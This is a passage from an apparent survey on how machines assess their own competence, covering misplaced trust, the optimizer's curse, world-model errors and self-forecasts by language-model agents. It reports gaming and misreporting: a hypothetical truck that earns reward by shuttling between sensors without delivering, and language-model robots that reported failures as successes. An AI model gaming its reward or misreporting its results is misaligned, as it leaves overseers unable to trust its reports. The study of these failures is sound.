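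Experiments with image classifiers have also produced mixed results. When people identified plants and animals with a classifier's help, showing them its probability for each label made them more accurate but not more confident. In another experiment, a classifier showed low confidence when it misjudged kinds of images it had not learned to classify. People then had a higher opinion of how the model worked and decided faster, but they performed worse, so measuring only opinions or only speed would have made the display seem successful.

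These results suggest that experiments should record reliance and performance separately. If neither improves, people may have ignored or misunderstood the report. If only reliance improves, the person may have had no better alternative to the machine. If only performance improves, the report may have helped in another way, for example by making an operator watch the robot more closely while leaving it in control. When a report has no effect, the separate metrics that Norton and colleagues propose for each stage would help identify which stage failed.

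### Separating a report's content from its presence

A warning on the screen may make people more careful even if it contains no information. Suppose three groups of dispatchers each decide on 200 runs, of which 100 would succeed and 100 would end in theft:

| Group | Approved runs that succeed | Approved runs that end in theft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Report that only makes people cautious | 60 | 40 | 20 |
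| Report that helps people tell the runs apart | 90 | 30 | 60 |

Both reports reduce thefts, so a researcher who counted only thefts would call both successful. But the cautious group is no better at telling good runs from bad. It avoids 20 thefts and loses 20 deliveries, a result the dispatcher could have achieved by simply approving fewer runs. The third group has more deliveries and fewer thefts. Either kind of report, or a mixture, could have produced the fewer failures and more aborted tasks in the navigation study.

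Researchers can separate the two effects by choosing the comparison group carefully:

| Comparison group | What an advantage over it would show |
|---|---|
| No report | The report helped, through its content or its presence |
| The same average success rate before every run | A forecast for each run helped more than a general track record |
| Real reports shuffled among the runs | Matching the right report to the right run mattered |

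The third comparison tests the content of the reports most directly, because the two groups see the same labels equally often and differ only in whether each label belongs to the run it is shown with. The random reports in the navigation study came close to this, but they also changed how often each label appeared. The informed robots seem never to have reported "fair" confidence, since the analysis of their reports covers only the other four labels, while a random robot would have reported it on about one task in five.

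If shuffled reports lead people to approve dangerous runs, accurate reports will look good by comparison even when they are no better than no report at all. An experiment therefore also needs a group that receives no reports. People given accurate reports should do better than both other groups, and comparing the shuffled-report group with the no-report group shows how much damage a machine with poor self-knowledge could do.

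Some experiments outside robotics have varied the content of a display while keeping its form. When 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's advice, well-calibrated confidence scores improved their accuracy by 20 per cent and miscalibrated ones by only 2 per cent. Both conditions displayed a score, so the presence of a score can't explain the difference. By contrast, an income-prediction experiment with 272 participants compared different levels of information about the AI's performance with none, and every level led to better results. That comparison alone doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the content of the information.

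Experimenters can also look for the effect of a report's content within a single group. If people use that content, their approval rate should rise steadily with the machine's actual chance of success, and more steeply than it does without the report. The navigation study's control proportions could support this analysis if the researchers compared them with each robot's real success rate on each map instead of the label it displayed. With random reports, control would still follow the labels but not the difficulty of the map.

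A convincing test would need more people than these studies had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 30 to 20 per cent, a researcher would need about 290 independent runs in each group. If each person does eight runs and the correlation between those runs is 0.2, the correction used above multiplies this by 2.4, to about 700 runs, or 87 people per group. Three groups would take about 260 people, roughly as many as in the delivery study. Testing good and erratic robots separately would double that number.

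## How a wrong self-model produces misplaced trust

A dispatcher who has learned to follow accurate reports will also follow inaccurate ones until something shows that they are wrong. The truck's own forecast often can't show this, because the planner and the self-assessment use the same world model. An error in that model can produce a bad plan and also make the plan look good.

### One error in two places

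Suppose the gang used to avoid the river road but now waits there every evening, and the truck's world model still contains the old habits. The planner chooses the river road because the simulated gang never goes near it. The self-assessment then simulates that plan 1,000 times using the same model. The gang stays away in those runs too, so the truck reports a 95 per cent chance of delivery when the real chance is 60 per cent.

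Running 100,000 simulations would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. A better planner could do harm by finding the river road that a weaker one would have missed. Solver quality would also stay high, because the reference planner uses the same model.

Errors damage a forecast most when they make the chosen plan look better than it is. If the model instead overestimated the danger of the river road, the planner would avoid it. The truck would lose a good route, but its report on the route it did choose could still be right.

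The error can also be about the truck itself. Conlon and colleagues, for example, tested erratic robots whose forecasts seem to have assumed that the robots would follow their plans.

### The optimizer's curse

Planning makes overestimates more likely to affect decisions, because options whose value happens to be overestimated are chosen more often. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should therefore expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is right on average.

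Suppose the truck can take any of three routes, each with a true success rate of 70 per cent. The model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the three estimates will average about 78 per cent, so the truck will usually overstate its chances. With 30 routes to choose from, the highest estimate will average about 90 per cent, although each route's true success rate is still 70 per cent.

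The effect weakens when one option really is the best, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In a 2007 correction to the paper, they fixed an error in their simulation. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 they had published. The chance of picking the best option is 73 per cent.

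Recalculating the winner's score with new simulations corrects only for luck in the first set of runs, because the new runs use the same model. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the typical value. If the truck's routes average 70 per cent, and the true differences between routes are about as large as the model's errors, an estimate of 90 per cent should come down halfway, to 80. This works when designers know roughly how large the model's errors are, but they won't know this if the gang has moved without anyone noticing.

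Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that the usual precautions don't solve the problem. They surveyed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two had estimated the gains with a predictive model. To test this practice, they simulated matching refugees to cities when no policy could do better than random assignment. The standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent. This result doesn't mean the published gains are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original research teams developed estimates that don't depend on a model.

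A model can pass a test on past data and still mislead. For example, dispatchers may have used the river road only by day, when 95 per cent of runs succeed. A model that ignores the time of day will forecast 95 per cent and match every batch of past runs. If the planner then starts using the road at night, when only half the runs succeed, the forecast stays at 95 per cent. Training a second model on a separate half of the records won't help, because those runs also took place by day. Bastani and colleagues construct stronger examples, in which the false gains appear even when past decisions were random.

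### How much real models flatter their plans

There are theoretical reasons to expect any imperfect model to produce some misplaced trust. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second is actually better. The paper proves that when the set of possible policies is large enough, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or values them all equally. But the proof doesn't imply that a planner will choose the overrated policy, or that the difference in value is large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which no reversal can exceed a chosen size.

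Measurements are mixed. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual rewards when controlling a simulated two-link pendulum, probably because its planner planned only a few steps ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested overestimated reward, by about 2 points when planning 10 steps ahead and about 2.5 when planning 30. Searching harder for a good plan doesn't seem to have been the main cause, since the planners differed little from each other and the paper attributes the overestimates to a value estimate that its training method pushes upwards.

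The bias is clearer in world models that generate video of what a robot will see. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared the success rates that such a model predicted with those in a physics simulator. For the baseline model, the line of best fit was

$$\text{predicted} = 0.919 \times \text{actual} + 0.087.$$

A robot policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would appear to succeed 91 per cent of the time, but one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would appear to succeed 18 per cent, because the model often showed a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. Retraining the model reduced its average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

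Small changes to a scene can also make a robot fail without the world model predicting it. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on pairs of similar scenes, where the robot's success rate was lower in the second scene than in the first. In one set of tasks, 95.2 per cent of the models' responses understated the drop. In the paper's main example, moving a laundry basket makes the robot's success rate collapse, but the model still predicts a high one.

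*Events, Not Pixels* (2026) may help explain how models that look accurate can get the result wrong. Across 26 Atari games, errors in predicted reward clustered at the moments when the player scored or the game ended. Similarly, a truck's model could predict nearly every minute of driving correctly and be wrong only about the minute when the gang catches up.

Better training data may help. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a world model designed to represent failures as well as successes. Its predicted success rates for six robot policies, each tested in 90 sessions, had a correlation of 0.983 with the actual rates. This is good evidence that the model can rank policies, but weaker evidence that its confidence is accurate, because the correlation would be the same if the model had added ten points to every prediction.

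### What a false report costs

The harm from a wrong forecast depends on the decision. Suppose again that a delivery earns 1 and a theft costs 4, but that cancelling is free. If the chance of success is $p$, approving a run is worth $5p - 4$ on average, so the dispatcher should approve it only if $p$ is above 0.8. The river road report gives 0.95, which makes the run look worth 0.75. The true chance is 0.6, so the report leads her to approve a run that loses 1 on average, when she could have cancelled and lost nothing.

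A forecast of 0.85 would have led to the same loss, because she would have made the same decision. A forecast of 0.3 would have been further from the truth than 0.85 but caused no loss, since cancelling was correct. An underconfident forecast can also cause a loss. If the truck reports 0.6 when its true chance is 0.95, she cancels a run worth 0.75.

A moderate error near the threshold can cause a greater total loss than a large one, because large errors cause greater losses per run but show up sooner. If the forecast of 0.95 were right, seven runs would include two or more thefts only 4 per cent of the time, but at the true rate they do so 84 per cent of the time. The dispatcher would therefore probably notice after about seven runs, having lost 7 on average. If the forecast were 0.85 and the truth 0.75, she would lose only 0.25 per run, but she would need roughly 110 runs for an equally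 good test, by which time she would have lost more than 27.

The possibility of error isn't always a reason to reject a report, however. If $w$ is the probability that the gang has moved to the river, the dispatcher's overall chance of success is $0.95 - 0.35w$, which stays above 0.8 until $w$ reaches about 43 per cent. A vague worry that the model may be out of date shouldn't change her decision, but a reliable sighting of motorcycles by the river should.

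### Which factors could catch which errors

FaMSeC's factors differ in what they can detect:

| Error | Example | Factor that could catch it | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected damage | A gearbox fault halves the truck's speed on hills | Model quality | Before the first hill, or if the speed sensor is faulty too |
| Missing variable | The model has no weight limits for bridges | Past experience, or the coverage part of intent alignment | If no earlier load was heavy enough to matter; coverage has no working measure |
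| Changed conditions | The gang moves to the river road | Model quality | Before the truck or a sensor encounters the gang there |
| Misread goal | The software takes the delivery deadline for a departure time | Intent alignment | If the software has no separate evidence of what the dispatcher meant |
| Standard the system can game | Points for passing sensors count towards success | None reliably | Each factor takes its own standard as given |

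Outcome assessment and solver quality, the two most developed factors, are missing from the third column because both rely on the world model. Outcome assessment can still reveal some misread goals if the dispatcher sets the standard separately.

The main weakness of model quality is that the surprise monitor has no observations to check until the truck is moving. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a truck with a hand-specified model can't test the model's fit before its first delivery on a new road network. They suggest proving in advance that the model has certain properties, such as a minimum probability that the truck can escape from particular places. That could expose a badly built model, but not one that is out of date because it perfectly describes last year's gang.

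Past experience can increase misplaced trust when conditions change. If the truck has 50 successful river deliveries on record, the past-experience factor will support the false forecast, and the record will take time to reflect the new thefts.

As an example of the table's last row, suppose the designers award 150 points whenever the truck passes a roadside sensor, to encourage it to keep track of the gang. Each step deducts 100 points, so the truck can gain 50 points a step by shuttling between two neighbouring sensors. If the standard is a total reward above zero, the truck meets it in every simulated run without delivering anything. The outcome score is 1, the planner has found an excellent plan for its rewards, and the model is accurate. Israelsen and colleagues warn that this could happen by accident when standards depend only on rewards. Intent alignment might expose the misplaced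 points, but only if its standard reflects what the dispatcher wants. A standard that counts the loads the shop receives would prevent this.

### Whether the factors can check one another

Israelsen and colleagues argue that two features protect against overconfidence. The factors form a hierarchy, so a low score casts doubt on the scores that depend on it, and the standard is external, so the system can't lower it to match its own performance. They admit that this protection is limited, because most of the data still come from the agent's own version of the task.

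The hierarchy is useful where a factor brings in evidence from outside the model. Model quality does this during a run, and past experience does it if somebody records real results. Outcome assessment and solver quality add no outside evidence before departure, so their agreement doesn't confirm the model.

Suppose the dispatcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is seriously wrong. If the truck passes a check that catches 70 per cent of wrong models and never raises a false alarm, that chance falls to about 7 per cent. A check that uses the same model would pass the truck whether or not the model was wrong, so the chance would still be 20 per cent, even though the two passes could look identical on a display.

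The Dunning-Kruger effect is a good comparison for the missing variable, because in the psychologist David Dunning's account, people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge they need to recognise that they lack it. A truck whose model has no weight limits will plan badly around weak bridges, and for the same reason it can't predict that one will collapse. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because the truck can be an excellent planner and still have a false model, and a false model can also make it underconfident. The tendency towards overconfidence also comes partly from the planner choosing the option that looks best, which has little to do with lack of skill.

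### Whether people notice

The dispatcher might catch an error that the machine can't detect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. In each of two experiments, 126 people guessed the city, saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group.

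In the first experiment, participants received no feedback. Only 26 per cent of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29 per cent of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Both rates are below the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three possible answers. These participants' trust ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the group whose AI gave accurate confidence scores, but their behaviour did.

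In the second experiment, the researchers told people beforehand whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. The table compares the two experiments. Misuse means accepting the AI's wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting its correct advice.

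| AI's confidence | Misuse, no warning | Misuse, warning | Disuse, no warning | Disuse, warning | Accuracy gain, no warning | Accuracy gain, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 28% | 29% | 73% | 73% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Too high | 41% | 32% | 73% | 80% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |
| Too low | 30% | 32% | 83% | 80% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |

When people were warned that the AI was overconfident, they accepted fewer of its wrong answers (misuse) but rejected more of its right ones (disuse), so their accuracy hardly improved. They had stopped trusting its answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as good as before. The warning may have encouraged this, because its example was an AI whose stated confidence is 90 per cent but which is right 70 per cent of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A warning that gave the true gap might have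 worked better.

Ten practice tasks were too few to show people how large the error was, because they can estimate a 70 per cent success rate only to within about 28 points either way. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 participants 50 trials to learn from. On each trial, participants judged whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence, and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten. Participants did about as well with an underconfident AI.

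People found it much harder to adapt when the AI was more often right at low confidence than at high confidence. Accuracy rose only from 42 to 69 per cent, and 44 per cent of participants failed to adapt, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other groups. This case could also arise in practice. If the gang learned which roads the truck rates as safest and waited there, the truck's most confident reports would become its least accurate.

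So people can correct for a biased report if they get steady feedback and the bias doesn't change. The participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment got feedback whatever they answered, but the dispatcher gets none on the runs she cancels. The AI's confidence in the experiment was also unusually informative, since a perfect judge could have used it to reach 97 per cent accuracy.

A false report can also distort how people see themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's, and that people who were already overconfident, but less so than the AI, became worse judges of their own accuracy. Adding a long explanation to the report may not help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 participants in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, but no better at telling right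 answers from wrong ones.

### Remedies

The most general remedy is for someone other than the truck to keep a record of real results. If the shop counts the loads that arrive, the count will reflect damage, missing variables, the gang's new habits and loopholes in the truck's rewards, even if nobody anticipated them. But the count won't identify the cause, and the record takes time to build up.

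The dispatcher also has to decide how much weight the forecast deserves against the record. Suppose she treats the forecast of 0.95 as equivalent to 20 earlier runs with 19 successes. After ten real runs with six successes, her estimate is

$$\frac{19+6}{20+10} \approx 0.83,$$

and she continues to approve runs. After 20 runs with 12 successes it is about 0.78, and she stops. If she had counted the forecast as only five runs, she would have stopped by the tenth. The less the designers have tested a model in present conditions, the fewer runs its forecast should count for.

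Records can even be used to assess a new planner before it drives. Bastani and colleagues favour methods that use only past cases in which a random choice matched what the new policy would have chosen. If earlier trucks chose between the bridge and the ferry by tossing a coin, about half of 100 runs will match the new planner's choices, and the success rate of those runs is a fair estimate of the planner's success rate in the same conditions. The method needs no model of the gang, but it quickly runs out of data. With five such choices per run, only about three runs in 100 would match on all five.

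Spot checks find errors sooner than waiting for failures to accumulate. An evaluator can choose runs at random and carry them out with a cheap load, whatever the forecast. As Zhang and colleagues' paired scenes suggest, the evaluator can also make a change that should matter, such as closing a road or doubling the load, and compare the drop in the forecast with the drop in real performance. Broad checks take a lot of work. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared its world model's predictions with 20 real trials for each of 18 robot policies, 360 in all, and found a correlation of 0.88.

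A second assessor helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. Another model trained on the same daytime records would also rate the river road as safe at night. Cao and colleagues' second-level assessment is more independent because it learns from real results. But the data for their robot arm covered only normal operation and camera failure, so the assessment's good performance on the arm doesn't indicate how it would respond to a damaged joint. A human inspector who walks round the truck before departure may add more independent evidence than a third model.

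Reports that state their assumptions are the cheapest remedy, and they can work before the first run. They help when the dispatcher knows something that the truck doesn't. Listing every assumption would bury the important ones, so the software could change each one in simulation and report only those that would take the forecast below her threshold. For the river road, the report might be:

> About 95 of every 100 runs like this one should arrive safely. If the gang has started using the river road, the number should be about 60. The truck has no information about the river road from the past month.

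This gives the dispatcher something specific to check, and she knows that only a fairly strong suspicion should change her decision. It may also avoid the general loss of trust that Li and colleagues' warnings caused, although their experiments didn't test this kind of warning. But the software can't vary an assumption that nobody has included in the model, so a weak bridge would still go unmentioned until an inspector or a failed delivery revealed it.

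## Applying the methods to learned agents and language models

The delivery truck finds its route by searching a world model that its designers wrote, and FaMSeC computes its scores from that search. Israelsen and colleagues develop their methods only for model-based agents like this one. Many newer systems plan differently or do not plan at all. A model-free reinforcement learner learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation, without learning what the action does to the world. Some robots get their plans from a language model, a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Software agents use language models to read code, run commands and edit files until they submit a fix.

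An engineer who can hand a bug to a software agent faces much the same decision as the dispatcher. She has to judge whether the agent will probably fix the bug and, once she has the patch, whether to merge the patch without checking it.

### What could supply each factor

FaMSeC's five questions still make sense for these systems, but the answers have to come from other data:

| Factor | Model-free learner | Robot planning with a language model | Software agent |
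|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Nothing at run time, since training fixed the rewards | Probabilities of different readings of the instruction | Questions to the user about the request |
| Model quality | A check for unfamiliar observations, or a separate reference model | Expected scenes compared with camera images | Predicted test results compared with actual ones |
| Solver quality | A stronger policy's results | A stronger planner's results | A stronger language model's results |
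| Outcome assessment | Runs in an outside simulator | Simulated runs, or the model's stated confidence | Trial runs in a copy of the code, or stated confidence |
| Past experience | Records of earlier runs | Success rates for each skill | Success rates on similar bugs |

A truck trained with model-free reinforcement learning reflects the dispatcher's preferences only through its training rewards, so it cannot adjust when she cares about potholes tonight. She can give a language model that request in her own words without translating it into rewards, but ordinary speech is still ambiguous.

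Assessing model quality requires comparing predictions with observations, but a model-free learner doesn't predict what it will observe. Ratheesh and colleagues worked around this by using a separate reference model for their spacecraft policy. A software agent could write down what it expects before each command, for example that a test will pass, and a monitor could count the wrong predictions.

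Solver quality should transfer most easily because the method only compares two systems' results. The surrogate would predict how often a stronger language model fixes a given type of bug. Past experience should be plentiful, since many users give the same model similar work, although each new version starts with no record.

### Why outcome assessment needs simulated futures

Many model-free learners store an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the average total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. This average is not enough for outcome assessment because it cannot distinguish the truck's safe slow route from its risky fast one. Some learners store a whole distribution of total rewards, from which software could compute partial moments, but the distribution covers only the reward used in training. If the dispatcher asks about arriving within 15 minutes, a truck with simulated runs can count how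 many arrived in time, while the learner would need new training.

A model-free agent chooses its actions without using a model of its environment, but its designers may still have one. If the agent practised in a simulator, engineers can run the finished policy there 1,000 times and compute the outcome score as before. The forecast then depends on the simulator's accuracy. This leaves a serious gap for agents that learned from real experience or that work in conditions no simulator covers.

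A software agent has the opposite problem. It can copy the code and carry out the whole task there, which produces real results instead of simulated ones, but it has to do all the work. It usually can't get a verdict on its patch, because it has no access to the tests or the reviewer that will judge it. A truck would be in the same position if it simulated 1,000 deliveries without finding out which ones arrived. Most of the substitutes below estimate that verdict.

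### Five substitutes

The simplest substitute is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed a model a Python problem, told it not to solve the problem yet, warned that a failure would be very costly, and asked for its chance of success as a percentage. This method works with any model and at any stage of a task, but the percentage is generated text and is not calculated from a count of successes.

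Token probabilities come from inside the model, which gives every possible next token a probability at each position. For a multiple-choice question, software reads the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescales them to add up to one. For a short answer, the software asks the model whether the proposed answer is true and compares the probabilities of "true" and "false". Saurav Kadavath and colleagues used this second method in 2022 and also introduced "P(IK)", the probability that "I know", which estimates whether a model will answer a question correctly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extend that idea from recalling facts to completing tasks.

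Longer outputs cause trouble. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a plan of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12, though the longer plan may be just as good. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

Both plans then score 1.11. Even so, perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and a badly mistaken plan can use very predictable words.

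Measuring agreement among samples requires running the agent several times on the same task and grouping the answers that mean the same thing. If group $k$ contains a share $p_k$ of the runs, the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ measures the disagreement. Eight identical answers give 0 bits, eight different ones give 3, and a split of six, one and one gives about 1.06. The method multiplies the computation by the number of runs and gives no result until they finish. Runs of one model also share its systematic errors, so they can agree on a wrong answer.

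A trained probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Engineers record the list of numbers $h$ that one layer computes as the model reads each of many tasks, let the model attempt them, and fit weights $w$ and $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

matches the successes and failures. On a new task, the probe gives a forecast before the model has written a word. Barkan and colleagues cite work that predicts answers' accuracy in this way from the question alone. A probe needs access to the network's internals, and engineers have to fit a new one whenever they retrain the model.

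Calculating success rates on similar tasks requires no access to the model. The engineer groups past bugs by type and size and counts how many the agent fixed in each group. Every bug in a group gets the same rate, but this is the baseline that every other method should beat.

### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Overconfidence fell as capability rose among the Claude models, but not among the GPT or Llama models. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise use it to solve the task before forecasting its success.

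They then offered models work contracts that paid a dollar for a correct program and charged a dollar for a wrong one. Each model saw nine contracts in sequence, could see its earlier results, and could solve about half of the contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon cut its acceptances to about half and began to make money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become stricter, but its forecasts were no better at separating good contracts from bad ones. Being stricter helped only because Sonnet could already rank the contracts to some extent, since refusing them at random would have earned nothing. The ranking was probably easier than usual because the researchers picked tasks that all the original models had solved or all had failed.

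Later models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on computer terminal tasks from the task descriptions alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, forecasts exceeded actual success rates by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model, and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because forecasts fell less than success rates did.

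The gap was even larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least an even chance of resolving. The researchers removed 13 that had already been solved or were badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7 per cent, but it resolved nine, or 10.3 per cent. Resolving nine open conjectures is remarkable, but the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 that a constant forecast of 10 per cent would have earned.

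Part of this gap is probably the optimizer's curse, because the model chose the problems it rated highly. The forecasts still ranked problems usefully, with a discrimination of 0.714. The 17 problems rated at 75 per cent or more included four of the nine successes. If the ratings were unrelated to success, that group would include four or more successes about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence for the ranking is encouraging but limited.

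### Forecasts during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues had ten models attempt 499 software tasks and asked them after every command to forecast whether they would succeed. As they worked, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. For four of the ten models, forecasts made after submission distinguished successes from failures significantly better than those made after the first command. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

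Kaddour and colleagues gave the forecasting to a second agent built on the same model as the one doing the work. It saw the partial work at three points, or the finished patch. These are its average forecasts on 100 harder software tasks:

| Model | Actual success | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
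| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Claude's forecast at the three-quarter point looks fairly accurate on average, but its discrimination between successes and failures was 0.52, close to guessing. Confidence had fallen by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, and the finished patch then raised it again. In one example, an agent that had only read the code gave a 45 per cent chance of success and named the main risk, an obscure setting. Another agent saw a tidy patch and gave 82 per cent, but the patch failed. For all three models, forecasts made before the work discriminated slightly better than reviews of the patch, although 100 tasks are too few to settle this.

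The error can change the engineer's decision. Suppose that merging a correct patch saves her four hours and merging a wrong one wastes three. If she relied on GPT's average forecast of 73 per cent, she would expect to save about 2.1 hours per patch by merging without checking. Because only 35 per cent of the patches are correct, she would actually lose about half an hour on each.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered forecasts about equally on good and bad patches, so rescaling the old forecasts could have achieved as much. For Claude and Gemini, forecasts fell further on bad patches, which suggests the search found real faults, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

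Results are more hopeful for agents that look up answers on the web, at least at the end of a task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three sets of difficult questions. Stated confidence at the final step had an average discrimination of 0.85. It beat perplexity in every case and beat agreement among eight runs on two of the three question sets. Halfway through the task, no measure averaged above 0.60.

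Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction during the search. One agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 per cent over four searches, then rose to 95 per cent when a new combination of clues led it to the right man. On one question set, agents changed direction in 87 per cent of runs, so early confidence often referred to a line of search that the agent later dropped. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. This is practical for a web search, but not for physical tasks where a failure can't be undone, such as a truck losing its load.

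It is unclear why final confidence worked so much better here than on software patches. One possible reason is that a page confirming every clue is strong evidence that an answer is right, whereas a patch can look right and still fail a test the agent hasn't seen. Robots can lack such evidence too. In the simulated tasks of *From Language to Action* (2026), every language model that had any failures reported some of them as successes, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported all of its failures as successes.

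### Training an agent to forecast its own result

Designers can also train the forecast directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, in text-based household tasks, text adventures and a simulated web shop. The live version of the training works like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times, and states with each action its confidence $c$ that the attempt will succeed.
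2. Each attempt ends in success ($Y=1$) or failure ($Y=0$), and that result labels all its steps.
3. Each step earns a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$, which is one minus its Brier score, along with rewards for success and for the correct format.
4. Training makes actions and confidence statements with above-average rewards more likely.

On the household tasks, this training cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. With a less resource-intensive version that used recorded attempts, discrimination in the web shop rose from 0.46 to 0.85.

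That second gain is somewhat less than it seems. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.80 in the web shop and did better than the trained confidence in the other two settings. Position in a run can reveal the result, for instance if failed attempts run longer. Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The trained agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one. An engineer deciding whether to delegate a bug mostly needs to know which tasks are hard, but a supervisor deciding whether to interrupt an attempt needs to know whether that attempt is going well.

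Before the training, the entropy of the model's token probabilities predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. The training made entropy a worse predictor than guessing in two of the three settings. A monitor that relied on token probabilities would have to be tested again after every round of training.

### Robots that ask for help

KnowNo, a method from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, uses confidence to decide when a robot should ask a person. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The method applies conformal prediction to the choice of the next step:

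1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model's token probabilities for the five letters become its confidence in each option. Choosing a letter avoids the problem of long plans looking improbable.
3. Beforehand, the designers collect about 400 example scenes and label the correct option in each.
4. They find the threshold that the correct option's confidence reached in slightly more than the desired share of those scenes.
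5. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option above the threshold. If one remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the target is 85 per cent and the threshold is 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both remain as options and the robot asks. If they get 0.90 and 0.05, it chooses the plastic bowl.

On average over scenes like the examples, the options kept will then include the correct one at least 85 per cent of the time, however poor the model's own probabilities are. Because the steps in a multi-step task depend on each other, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest confidence the model gave the correct step at any point.

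| Robot and task | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help requested | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 51% |
| Arm sorting food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of tasks | 38% |

The plans met their targets, but the kitchen robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes that the robot has perceived the scene correctly and can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers correctly. When they used GPT-3.5, a weaker model, as the planner, correct plans stayed at 87 per cent while requests for help rose to 86 per cent. Because the person's help compensated for the weaker model, the help rate is a better measure of the robot's competence than the success rate.

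In FaMSeC's terms, KnowNo mostly addresses intent alignment, since many of its test scenes are built around an ambiguous instruction. It gives no forecast that a dispatcher could compare with her own standard before the job begins.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce the interruptions by training the language model so that conformal prediction leaves a single option more often, and it reports substantially fewer requests for help. Other work extends the idea. *INSIGHT* (2025) generates requests for help in models that turn images and instructions directly into movements, and *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that navigate by written directions.

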